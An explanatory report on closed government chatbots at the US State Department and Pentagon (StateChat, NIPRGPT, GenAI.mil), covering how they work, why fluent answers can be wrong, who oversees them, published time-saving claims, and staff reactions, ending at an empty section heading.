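# Government language models in diplomacy and defence: StateChat, NIPRGPT and the problem of oversight

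## What a closed government language model is and who oversees it

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text by estimating which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. Its developers train it to do this on billions of words. A chatbot is a language model that people use by typing into a text box. Western foreign and defence ministries now run language models on their own networks, where staff use them to draft, translate, summarise and search. The best documented are StateChat, at the US State Department, and two systems at the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), NIPRGPT, which the Air Force closed in December 2025, and its Pentagon-wide successor, GenAI.mil. Each is a closed deployment, meaning that only authorised staff can use it and it runs in an environment the government has approved for its own data.

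Companies supply most of the underlying technology. StateChat works with software from Palantir and Microsoft, as Reuters reported in *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini, added versions of ChatGPT and Grok around the start of September 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*. The vocabulary in official papers has also changed. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an October 2026 cable that requires the phrase "super intelligence" in emails, speeches, websites and job titles, while legal language and historical records keep the old wording.

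### Why a fluent answer can be false

The Belfer Center's *AI for Diplomats* describes how developers train a chatbot in three stages. First, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text by training on a vast collection of writing. Developers then show it many examples of good answers. Finally, people rate competing answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones. This training does not give the model a store of checked facts to consult. The model produces true and false sentences by the same calculation, and they read equally well.

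Scoring makes the problem worse. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and testing reward a guess over an admission of doubt. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, a model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by answering and zero by declining, so developers who tune for the test end up with a model that answers. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.6 points on average (0.2 minus 0.8), and declining would be better. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the existing tests rescored. Human raters also encourage guessing because they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones (*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, 2025).

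Researchers disagree about how much of this can be fixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must produce false output on some inputs. The proof does not give the error rate on an ordinary embassy cable, which is the number a ministry needs. The same review cites evidence that larger models can estimate their own accuracy fairly well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. But diplomats rarely ask questions in that form, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* holds that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. A confident tone is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. Moving the model onto a government network does not change this, because the network only limits who can read the text.

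### From question to log

Suppose a desk officer wants to know what an embassy reported last month about a port strike. She signs in with her department credentials and types her question into a web page, which is the interface. Before sending her question to the model, the interface adds standing instructions on role and tone, rules for sensitive content, and the conversation so far. It resends the conversation each time because, as the Belfer Center explains, the model has no memory of its own between messages.

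In many deployments the interface also searches internal files for documents relevant to the question and copies parts of them into the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them. This is called retrieval. StateChat can draw on cables, internal reports and documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system, according to the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026). Its first test version was not connected to any of these. Retrieval gives the officer something to check the answer against, but if the search misses the one cable that matters, the model will write an equally fluent answer from the other documents.

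The model then produces its answer fragment by fragment. Filters outside the model may block the answer or black out parts of it before the officer sees it.

The system should log each question, the passages retrieved, the answer, the time and the model version. Without the passages, nobody can later tell whether a bad answer came from the search or the summary. Under a US government memo, *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025), system owners must capture prompts and generated text as potential records, then identify which count as official records. The log also needs protection. The General Services Administration, which provides shared services to US agencies, notes in the *Privacy Impact Assessment* for its own chatbot that prompts, uploaded files, outputs and user feedback may all contain personal information.

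### What an unclassified system can hold

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified US government information that officials must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. The State Department's older term is sensitive but unclassified (SBU). Secret is a classified level that, under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, covers information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause serious damage to national security. Britain's nearest match for CUI is OFFICIAL information marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE. The match is loose because OFFICIAL is the lowest tier of the British classification system, whereas CUI lies outside the American one. British SECRET corresponds roughly to American Secret.

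StateChat handles sensitive but unclassified material, according to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026). The State Department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher, says in MeriTalk's *State CIO Kelly Fletcher* that the department has since put generative AI on its classified network as well.

Unclassified documents can still do harm if they leak. State Department staff wrote an average of 6,300 cables a day in 2023, according to *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, a case study from the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that helped pay for StateChat. Many cables report what local contacts told an embassy. A leaked cable that names a contact can endanger that person whatever its marking, and a leaked contract file can reveal the government's position to a bidder.

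Another danger comes from combining information. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* includes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive in the enterprise security division of the technology company Broadcom. A system has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the system writes an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. Lee sells products for this problem and offered no real incident, but his reasoning holds. An answer can need a higher security marking than any of its source files, and perhaps a higher one than the network is allowed to carry.

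### Four uses and the price of a mistake

Errors do the least harm in drafting, provided that the person who asked for the text knows the subject and reads it before it goes out. An invented date in a routine letter only needs correcting. Errors do more harm when the reader cannot check the text. Pentagon officials have spoken of using GenAI.mil to produce reports for Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and a committee that receives such a report cannot tell which sentences an official verified.

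Summary and search tools typically err by leaving something out. A reader who gets one page in place of forty cables can spot an odd claim but won't notice that another is missing. The Army limits the risk for its recruiters by having their chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, draw on a curated set of approved procedures. The stakes are also modest, since a wrong answer about an enlistment waiver mostly wastes time.

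Mistakes do more harm in analysis that informs a decision, because they can be hard to detect in the decision itself. In June 2025 Reuters described a cable under which StateChat would help pick the foreign service officers who sit on promotion boards. If the tool passed over qualified people for a bad reason, the list of names would not show it. Fletcher also wants AI to show diplomats how other countries have voted alongside the United States in international bodies. A miscount there could steer an embassy towards the wrong government.

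An agent is a language model that can take actions in other systems over several steps, so its mistakes take effect before anyone reads them. The State Department's agent, Beacon, handles personnel, relocation and IT requests inside Microsoft Teams, where failures are minor and reversible. Fletcher gave Beacon "a C" in her interview with MeriTalk and said she wants staff to build agents for their own work. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The 85 hours saved presumably included time an officer spent looking at the material.

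A tool's use can change without anyone deciding that it should. For example, readers who have no time to open the originals end up using a summary as analysis.

### Who can see what

The user is the first overseer and the only one who sees every answer when it matters. She knows the question, can open the sources if the interface shows them, and may know the country, but she cannot see whether colleagues have received the same wrong answer. Users also vary in skill. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) argues that staff learn to recognise when output needs verification by taking part and learning from peers, and that deploying a platform does not teach them this.

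The department's AI and security offices see the whole system, including test results, access rights, logs and complaints. At State, cybersecurity teams, privacy and records staff and independent testers all had a part in StateChat, according to the department's playbook. These offices can spot patterns that no user could, but only if they have the staff to look. In February 2026, the Responsible AI Division of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a report of 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026, and that its working council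 had not met from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority.

GAO and the inspectors general inside each department are independent auditors who can demand documents and interview officials who would never speak to a reporter. But their reviews come late and cover only a sample of projects. For the October report, GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 projects out of more than 300, as KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Those projects were weapons and battlefield tools, so the answers are only indirect evidence about office chatbots. GAO has broader data on civilian agencies, which must inventory their AI uses every year, a requirement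 from which the Pentagon is exempt. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used the inventories of 11 agencies and found that generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

Of the bodies that oversee these models, legislatures and courts have the most power but see the least of how the models are used. In January 2026 Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, then sent him eight questions. Grassley had to ask for a list of the uploaded files and the findings of the internal review, and even whether the press account was accurate. Judges depend even more on others, because a case reaches court only if someone sues, and the evidence exists only if someone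 kept it. Legislatures and courts therefore rely on the logs and on the department's candour.

### The case for an official chatbot, and the reply

The Gottumukkala affair also illustrates the main argument for closed deployments, that officials will use chatbots whatever the rules are and so should have a safe one. CISA confirmed to the press that it blocked ChatGPT for its staff and that its acting head used it under a temporary exception, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Chief’s ChatGPT Use Reveals ‘Shadow AI’ Risks* (2026). In a Thomson Reuters survey cited in Butler's *Shadow AI in government* (2026), 27% of government professionals said they use AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned, compared with 34% of professionals in general. Thomson Reuters sells AI products to this market, and the survey figure does not measure how many respondents pasted in anything sensitive. Still,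 Butler argues persuasively that a ban tends to make staff hide their use, which prevents security offices from logging it.

The State Department encouraged staff to try ChatGPT during the Biden administration, while it was opening its own internal chatbot to a thousand people. Its chief data and AI officer, Matthew Graviss, said that public tools worked well enough for public information, according to FedScoop's *State Department encouraging workers to use ChatGPT*. On that view, the closed system is for text that staff may not paste into public tools.

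The counterargument is that an official chatbot not only diverts existing use but also creates new use, and gives the output a department's authority. The claim about new use has decent support. Fletcher told MeriTalk that it took "months and months" to get even half of her department to use generative AI, with repeated messages from the top and a network of local advocates. If most staff had already been pasting cables into public chatbots, persuading them to use a safe substitute would have taken less effort. StateChat now reaches 62,000 employees, about 78% of a workforce that TMF puts at 80,000. If unsanctioned use at State was anywhere near the 27% in the survey, the department persuaded most StateChat users to start using generative AI.

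The claim about trust is weaker. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt, makes it plausible that an official tool would get less scrutiny than a website. But TMF reports only users, hours saved and the 96% who would recommend the tool to a colleague, and none of these measures how often people check its answers. The argument from public chatbots is a good reason to build a closed system, but it doesn't justify checking that system's output less. A closed system lowers the risk of leaks, but it also brings in new users, which increases the amount of machine-written text that somebody has to read critically.

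### Dates, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT as a research preview.
- May 2024: Technology Modernization Fund money allows State to start testing StateChat, with about 150 people.
- June 2024: The Air Force launches NIPRGPT.
- June 2025: A State Department cable assigns StateChat a part in choosing promotion boards.
- December 2025: The Air Force closes NIPRGPT in favour of GenAI.mil.
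- July 2026: State publishes its playbook, and GenAI.mil nears 1.7 million users, as Kelley (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*.
- 31 August 2026: The Pentagon adds an OpenAI product to its tools for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.
- 14 October 2026: GAO publishes its findings on the Pentagon's understaffed Responsible AI Division.

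## StateChat: the State Department's chatbot

The State Department had spent five years on smaller data projects when it began testing StateChat in 2024. Its Center for Analytics, set up in 2019, ran twelve six-month "campaigns" in which technical staff worked with the people who would use a tool and the people who would write its rules. One early campaign used generative AI to digitise, translate and extract data from more than 115,000 documents to help the department meet new accounting requirements. The department's Generative AI Playbook of July 2026 credits that campaign with saving 76,500 hours. That is about 40 minutes a document, which is believable for reading a foreign-language paper and typing out its key data by hand.

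The department wrote the playbook to help other agencies build similar tools, so it is a better guide to the order of the work than to the quality of the result. It divides the work into seven phases, and *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout* (Smith, 2026) lists how long each takes. Groundwork takes two to three years, alpha and beta testing four to six months each, launch four to six weeks, adoption six to eight months, deeper functions another four to six months, and an impact assessment six to eight weeks. Run one after another, the phases take between 3.7 and 5.4 years, and more than half of that is groundwork done before anyone uses the chatbot.

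### A deliberately bare prototype

The Technology Modernization Fund began its $18.2 million investment in May 2024. The money paid for infrastructure, specialist staff and secure connections to AI models, and about 150 people then tested a first version for several weeks. The prototype gave each user a single conversation, which it deleted after 24 hours, and it took hours to process an uploaded document. These limits helped the team set priorities, because testers immediately asked for better uploads and access to the department's own data. The testers were not typical diplomats, because the department picked security and governance staff, people who knew AI, and known heavy users of chatbots.

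Each major release went through functional tests, AI performance tests and trials by prospective users. The functional tests covered heavy load, security controls, accessibility for disabled staff, and whether updates had broken existing features. The performance tests checked for problems such as misinformation and answers that were inaccurate in context. Specialists in independent testing also assessed StateChat against seven qualities, including safety, privacy and reliability, and ten categories of risk chosen for diplomatic work. The results helped StateChat get a conditional authority to operate, which is a provisional security approval, and full approval took about a year.

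Graviss, the department's data and AI chief at the time, told reporters that his team tried several models for StateChat before choosing OpenAI's, which Microsoft supplied through its Azure cloud. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State's AI chatbot journey started with collaboration*, Palantir helped with the interface and with connecting the models, Deloitte helped analyse prompts and answers, and a firm called Bright Star worked on independent audits of whether the system met its specification (verification) and did what its users needed (validation).

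Deloitte's task matters most for day-to-day oversight, because it can reveal patterns that no single user sees. It also presumably lets contractors read some of what diplomats type. Bright Star was separate from the team that built StateChat, but its independence was limited because it worked under contract to the department, which wanted StateChat to succeed.

### From 150 users to 62,000

The beta grew from 150 to 8,000 users in five months. Volunteers filled in an automated form and signed in with their department credentials. The team kept telling them that "StateChat is in beta, and it shows", which lowered expectations and encouraged them to report faults.

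The team invented a procedure called Thunderdome to decide what to build next. Staff gathered comments from six channels, about 800 survey responses and 22 interviews with heavy users. They grouped the requests, discussed which were feasible and useful, and put a shortlist to a user vote. After the first round, the team published a six-month plan based on the ten most-requested features. This is a sensible way to find out what people want, but users rarely ask for protection against errors they haven't noticed, so someone else has to add source links, warnings and accuracy checks to the list.

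The department decided that beta testing could end when the main functions worked reliably under load, the team had fixed critical defects, users consistently gave positive feedback and kept returning, and support staff and senior officials were ready for a wider launch. User satisfaction, however, is a weak guide to accuracy. The team also separated mission-critical functions, which needed near-perfect reliability, from lower-risk ones that it could release with some flaws. That distinction is hard to maintain in a chatbot because people use the same summary button for a newsletter and an ambassador's briefing.

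StateChat grew from 12,000 to 23,000 users in its first quarter of live operation, Smith reports. Amy Ritualo, the acting chief data and AI officer, put the number at about 40,000 in June 2025, and it passed 62,000 a year later. Fewer people use the tool in a given week. In March 2025 John Silson, director of analytics at the Center for Analytics, said StateChat averaged about 10,000 users a week, according to FedScoop's *Mobile app, cable queries among planned expansions of State Department’s AI chatbot* (2025).

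The fund's page also reports "98% adoption across global posts". MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* shows that this is the share of diplomatic posts. That is about 265 of some 270 embassies and consulates, and a large embassy could count as an adopter with only a few users. The share of staff is lower, at about 78%.

### Cables, files and the manual

Silson also described the standing instructions that StateChat adds to each question. They might tell the model to answer as a mid-career State Department professional and to write a summary in a set format. These instructions improve the answer's style and layout but give the model no new facts about a country, which have to come from documents.

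In March 2025 the department was still working on adding cables to StateChat. Silson wanted staff to be able to ask when the department last met a particular person, or what its officials around the world had said on a subject. By July 2026 the department had connected StateChat to its cables and files. These supply more recent information than the model's training data, which stops at a fixed date. When the department replaced Anthropic's Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that date moved back from June 2025 to May 2024, according to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

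Silson's first example, saying when officials last met a minister, is harder than it sounds because the search has to find the most recent cable about him, however the embassy spelled his name. If it finds only an older cable, StateChat can give the wrong date and cite a genuine document for it. An officer who opens that cable will see the meeting described there and may well accept the date.

The department also built FAMsearch, which answers questions using the Foreign Affairs Manual, its rulebook. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* puts the manual at 30,000 pages. FAMsearch used to have its own tab and now runs in the background of StateChat, an early step towards the agents the department wants. Staff no longer have to know which tool to open. But an officer asking about a travel allowance needs to know whether the answer came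 from the manual or from the model's general training, and that is harder to tell when the search runs in the background, unless the interface shows the passage used.

Graviss also wanted to use AI on a larger job, the department's three major sets of reports, which include those on human rights and human trafficking. He estimated that they take more than 150,000 hours to produce. The AI would summarise material that staff collect over the year, translate it into English and suggest which section of a report it belongs to, and people would do the writing. Having people write the final text prevents some embarrassing errors, but it does less to prevent the tool from leaving out cases or filing them under the wrong heading.

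The same platform supports more than 120 projects that staff have built for their own use, including crisis-management tools. An article in The Foreign Service Journal argues that this is the better approach, because headquarters cannot foresee every embassy's needs and diplomats who lack a suitable tool will find a commercial one. It cites a hackathon where teams built ten usable tools in hours. The speed is impressive, but it may leave a reviewer with 120 small systems to understand as well as one large one.

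### Training and rules

Within weeks of starting alpha testing, the team had set up office hours, a feedback button, a weekly newsletter and a discussion group on Microsoft Teams. It later designed training for different skill levels and kinds of work. The playbook, quoted by Nextgov, calls this approach "meet users where they are". According to TMF, the department has also written guidance on responsible use and rules on how staff may use the tools.

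The department had trained roughly 55,000 people by October 2026, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a summary of a webcast sponsored by two technology companies. Even if all of them use StateChat, about 7,000 of its 62,000 users have had no training. The summary also warns that familiarity with AI "does not necessarily mean confidence", and that employees still need to learn when to question an answer. Attendance figures don't measure whether they have learned this, so a short test that includes some false answers would be more informative.

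### What the 2025 survey measured

The department surveyed its users from 26 August to 26 September 2025. About 3,700 employees began the questionnaire, and 2,706 (73%) gave enough answers to analyse. Among regular users, 90% said StateChat saved them time. The average reported saving was 1.6 hours per week per task.

Staff chose whether to take part, and the department said that statistical inference is not appropriate, so the results should not be projected onto the whole workforce. The usable responses came from about 7% of the 40,000 users Ritualo had counted in June. People who like a tool are probably more willing to answer questions about it, and the 90% covers only regular users, so it leaves out anyone who tried StateChat and gave up. IBTimes UK found that the department, in its playbook, blames the loss of some early enthusiasts on "accumulated small barriers", including promised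 features that never arrived.

Regular users who saved no time complained of poor answers, weak links to the systems they already used, and checking that took longer than doing the task by hand. Staff at the General Services Administration (GSA) had similar complaints about their own chatbot. In GSA's 2025 evaluation, 33% of survey respondents named inaccurate content as a barrier to using it more, and the same share named poor output quality. 52% complained that it did not fit into their existing workflows. GSA also examined five weeks of user logs and interviewed six people. Logs don't measure accuracy either, but they record how often people use a tool, while survey answers depend on respondents' memory and goodwill.

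The complaint about checking deserves more attention than the small number of people who made it suggests. Suppose two officers each ask for a summary of ten cables. One reads it, moves on and truthfully reports saving an hour. The other opens all ten cables, finds that the summary missed a warning, rewrites it and reports no saving. The first officer's answer makes the department's figures look better than the second's does, although only the second officer produced a reliable summary. The survey cannot show how many of the 90% worked like the first officer. It also doesn't deduct the time a colleague later spends correcting the mistake.

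To measure accuracy, the department would need to have subject experts check a sample of logged answers against the source documents. It could then report the time saved on correct answers, which is the figure another ministry would want before copying the project.

### Do the published savings add up?

TMF's case study gives three very different figures for time saved: 2 hours a week for the average user, 20,000 hours a week across the top uses, and a projection of nearly 2 million hours for 2026.

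| Published figure | Hours a week | Hours a year | Users needed at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a week, if all 62,000 users saved it | 124,000 | 6.4 million | 62,000 |
| 20,000 hours a week across top uses | 20,000 | 1.04 million | 10,000 |
| Nearly 2 million hours in 2026 | about 38,000 | 2 million | about 19,000 |

The annual projection is almost twice what the weekly figure would give over a year. Less common uses might account for the difference, or the fund might expect rapid growth during the year, but it does not explain the calculation on its page. Multiplying the average saving by the total number of users would be a mistake, as the first row shows. The 20,000 hours would fit about 10,000 people saving two hours each, and 10,000 is also the number of weekly users Silson gave in March 2025.

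He also estimated that StateChat was saving 20,000 to 30,000 hours a week, five months before the impact survey opened. StateChat had received about 3 million prompts by then. Spread evenly over the 45 or so weeks since May 2024, that makes 67,000 prompts a week, so each would have had to save between 18 and 27 minutes. Use was growing, so the weekly number in March was probably higher and the saving per prompt lower. The saving still seems high for an average that includes follow-up questions and failed attempts. Silson said that a model like ChatGPT can need a couple of prompts to get an answer right.

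The survey's 1.6 hours doesn't match the fund's 2 hours either, because the survey's figure is per task. At that rate, someone who uses StateChat for three tasks would save 4.8 hours a week. An overall average of 2 hours would mean that the typical user uses it for little more than one task.

On cost alone, the award may still have been good value even if the department's savings are heavily overstated. TMF values the projected 2 million hours at $94 million, or $47 an hour. At that rate, saving about 387,000 hours would cover the $18.2 million award. That is about 7,400 hours a week for a year, well under half the 20,000 claimed. However, the award was only part of the funding, and the calculation assumes that staff used the saved time well and that errors added no costs.

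### Choosing the people who decide promotions

According to the cable of 9 June 2025, reported by Satter and Pamuk of Reuters, StateChat's technology would "perform unbiased selection" of members for the promotion boards, formally the Foreign Service Selection Boards, based on their skill codes and grades. Officials would then screen the list for disciplinary and security problems. A spokesperson said the evaluations themselves "will not be done by AI".

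People still rank the candidates, but the choice of those people matters a great deal. Each year about 20 boards assess more than 10,000 employees, of whom about 1,400 are promoted, according to GAO's *Foreign Service Promotions* (2024). Each board generally has three to five Foreign Service members and must include one member of the public. Boards can also refer low-ranked employees to another panel for possible forced retirement.

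There was a reasonable argument for changing how the department filled the boards. It had relied on volunteers, and in a 2022 survey employees said promotions lacked fairness and objectivity. The department's inspector general also found in 2022 that the responsible office could not show it had considered all the required criteria when choosing public members. A blind draw from everyone eligible would make it harder for an official to pick friends.

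A language model is a poor tool for making that draw. The task is to list everyone with the right skill code and grade, remove those who are ineligible, and choose at random. A database and a random-number generator can do this in seconds, and if officials keep the list and the generator's starting number, an auditor can repeat the draw and get the same names. With a language model, the order of the list or the familiarity of a name can affect the choice, and the model may skip people on a long list without any sign of it. The reported wording is also consistent with a better method, in which StateChat only helped write the database query or other software on the platform made the selection. The department could show which method it used by publishing the procedure.

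Even a random draw could break the rules. The law calls for the boards to include "a substantial number of women and members of minority groups", and the cable did not mention either. Officials told GAO that they met the requirement for women by putting at least one on every board. If, for illustration, 40% of eligible officers were women and each board had four Foreign Service members, the chance of drawing four men would be 0.6 to the fourth power, or about 13%. A year's 20 boards would then include two or three with no woman among those members. Someone would have to correct the draw afterwards, and the screening described in the cable was for other purposes.

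Before the cable went out, the department had postponed the boards, due to start on 27 May, and told the members it had chosen that it no longer needed them. The American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), which represents the diplomats, objected that the law and the department's own manual make the director general of the Foreign Service responsible for staffing the boards (AFSA, 2025). After the cable, AFSA asked how the department would meet its obligations on women and minorities, but did not comment directly on the use of AI. When the promotion lists came out in August, it complained that the department refused to release information about them. AFSA's *Statement on the 2025 Foreign Service Promotion Lists* (2025) relied instead on estimates gathered from the diplomats affected.

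## From NIPRGPT to GenAI.mil: the Pentagon's chatbots

The State Department built one chatbot for its whole workforce. The Pentagon has about 3 million service members, civilians and contractors, and until late 2025 its branches chose their own tools. The Air Force ran an experiment, the Army set up a workspace on a commercial product, and some staff used public chatbots. In December 2025 Pentagon leaders launched GenAI.mil, a single website offering commercial models, and told everyone to use it.

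### The Air Force experiment

In June 2024 the Air Force opened NIPRGPT to Air Force and Space Force personnel, including civilians and contractors with a military smart card. The name comes from NIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for unclassified work. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the chatbot, called it an "experimental bridge" in its launch announcement. Staff could use it for letters, background papers and code while larger commercial products went through the military's security checks. The Air Force would measure computing efficiency and security compliance, and use what it learned to write policy and decide what to buy.

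More than 80,000 airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) tried NIPRGPT in its first three months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. By December 2025, an Air Force spokesperson said, 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it. That total covers 18 months and includes people who may have used it only once.

Some AI companies, which had an obvious interest in selling their own systems, complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on NIPRGPT. But according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*, an Air Force spokesperson described NIPRGPT itself as a set of commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with AFRL. The underlying models reportedly included Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, but the Air Force never published the list. This made the tool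 harder to use well, because users who don't know which model wrote an answer can't look up that model's known weaknesses or when its training data ends.

### The Army blocks it

On 17 April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, which it could do because each network commander decides which security risks to accept. NIPRGPT had an authority to operate, but a former Air Force technical adviser told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Pentagon policy encourages, but does not require, other commands to recognise such approvals. The adviser called blocking another service's approved tool "a big lever to pull". John Weiler, who campaigns for reform of Pentagon technology buying, said he had not heard of anything like it in 35 years.

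Gabriel Chiulli, chief technology officer of the Army's Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, said the decision was his. An Army study, Project Athena, had asked soldiers how they used NIPRGPT, another military chatbot called CamoGPT, and similar tools. Their answers persuaded Chiulli that experimental chatbots were putting Army data at risk. He thought the many disclaimers on NIPRGPT's home page left soldiers unsure what they could do, and he worried that the Army's guidance on its own data might contradict the Air Force's. He also wanted the Army to be able to produce chatbot records in response to freedom of information requests.

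Chiulli rejected the milder option of issuing clearer guidance. "Soldiers will soldier", he said, and will use any helpful website they can reach. That is also the usual argument for providing an official chatbot, and it exposes a weakness in his plan. The Army's replacement arrived weeks after the block, so soldiers who relied on NIPRGPT and had no other approved tool had a reason to try a public one in the meantime.

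Cost was the biggest factor after security. NIPRGPT was free to users in every service but ran on research money, and Chiulli did not know when "that spigot was going to turn off". He was right to worry, because eight months after the block the Air Force announced at short notice that it was closing NIPRGPT.

The replacement, the Army Enterprise LLM Workspace, runs on Ask Sage, a commercial product that gives users one interface to several companies' models. Ask Sage's founder, Nick Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, says users can load their data once and query it with different models. He also says the system tags data so that only people entitled to a file can access it. Ask Sage is also authorised for Secret and Top Secret material. The company later announced a $10 million deal that extended the workspace to the Joint Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense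 and the combatant commands, which run military operations.

Most software of this kind charges for each licence holder, whether or not that person logs in. Ask Sage charges by the token, the small unit of text from which a model builds its answers, so an office can see what its own use costs. This suited Chiulli, who wanted soldiers to understand that "AI is not free". But under token pricing, an officer who asks for sources and then tests the answer with three more questions spends more of the budget than one who accepts the first reply.

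### One portal and an order to use it

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, unveiled GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025. He promised that 3 million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). The first product was Google's Gemini for Government. The Pentagon, as the War Department (2025), announced that all tools on the site were certified for controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5 (IL5), its cloud-security level for certain sensitive unclassified data.

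Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told all staff to log in and start using the site in their work at once. He also wanted AI in their "battle rhythm every single day" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*).

The Air Force had planned to close NIPRGPT in 2026. Instead, its data and AI office told users in a memo that the tool would shut on 31 December 2025, when the current contract ended, and sent them to GenAI.mil or other approved systems. Users had three weeks from GenAI.mil's launch, over Christmas, to save their own files. The office conceded in the memo that GenAI.mil "may not meet every specific need".

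Closing NIPRGPT made sense in principle because, as Chiulli had argued, two overlapping chatbots cost more than one and can lead to conflicting instructions. It is harder to defend closing it before anyone had filled the gaps that the Air Force, in its own memo, said it was still identifying.

DefenseScoop reported in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* that five of the six branches had made GenAI.mil their preferred platform by early February 2026. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, names the five as the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The Army changed its preferred platform less than a year after setting up its own workspace. The Navy made the move compulsory, ordering all Navy and Marine Corps organisations in a January memo to switch to GenAI.mil by 30 April, according to Military Times.

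### What staff objected to

Many staff first heard of GenAI.mil from a pop-up that read "I want YOU to use AI". One senior Army official said people in their office wondered whether an adversary had hacked their computers. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) collected this and other reactions just over a week after the launch. The interviews show what went wrong for some staff, but most of the people interviewed were anonymous, and there were too few of them to show how common any view was among 3 million people.

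The most frequent complaint was about training. Sources said the Pentagon had provided no comprehensive guide or formal training, and that its only instruction was a ban on uploading personal data. The launch announcement had promised free training for everyone, so there may have been sessions that had not yet reached these users. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force decided not to use the tool until someone told him which tasks it was for.

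Even the ban on personal data was hard to follow. Staff told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues were using GenAI.mil for awards packages and performance reviews, which are about particular people. Navy guidance still prohibits personally identifiable and protected health information on the platform. A supervisor can leave out the name and add it afterwards, but a sergeant's posting history and list of medals may still identify them. People new to chatbots are unlikely to realise this unless someone tells them.

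A more technical complaint was about the sources of Gemini's answers. Earlier military chatbots retrieved passages from documents that units or users had chosen, but Gemini also drew on web content by default. The Pentagon claimed in its announcement that grounding answers in Google Search "dramatically reduces" false output, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that it was "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", but neither gave measurements.

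The official overstated the case. Web search helps with questions such as who became a country's defence minister last week, because the model's training data may be months old. It is much riskier for maintenance procedures, because the web may hold an outdated manual for the same equipment, and an answer based on that manual will still cite a real page. Users could switch the web content off, but the official doubted that novices would know the setting existed. Leaving web content off by default would have been easier than training 3 million people to find the setting.

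Some users were pleased. A senior Army official thought Gemini was one of the best models the military had supplied, perhaps the best. An infantry corporal used it to write standard operating procedures for his company and found that it raised points he had missed, though he stressed that everything needed to be checked. A reservist got 60-day training plans that were acceptable but lacked the military's doctrinal terms. But the defence official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT.

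The office that owns GenAI.mil did not give DefenseScoop an interview or answer its detailed questions before publication. At the Hudson Institute, a think tank, in June 2026, Michael said that before GenAI.mil, staff did not know where to find AI or what they could use it for, and "the rules were unclear, so we just blew through that", according to DefenseScoop (2026). The rise in users supports his point about access, but some staff said in December that the rules were still unclear.

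Staff had also asked who could see their prompts and whether companies would train models on them. OpenAI later said that data processed on GenAI.mil stays within the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models. This assurance covers only one supplier, and users cannot verify it from the chat window.

### How many people use GenAI.mil?

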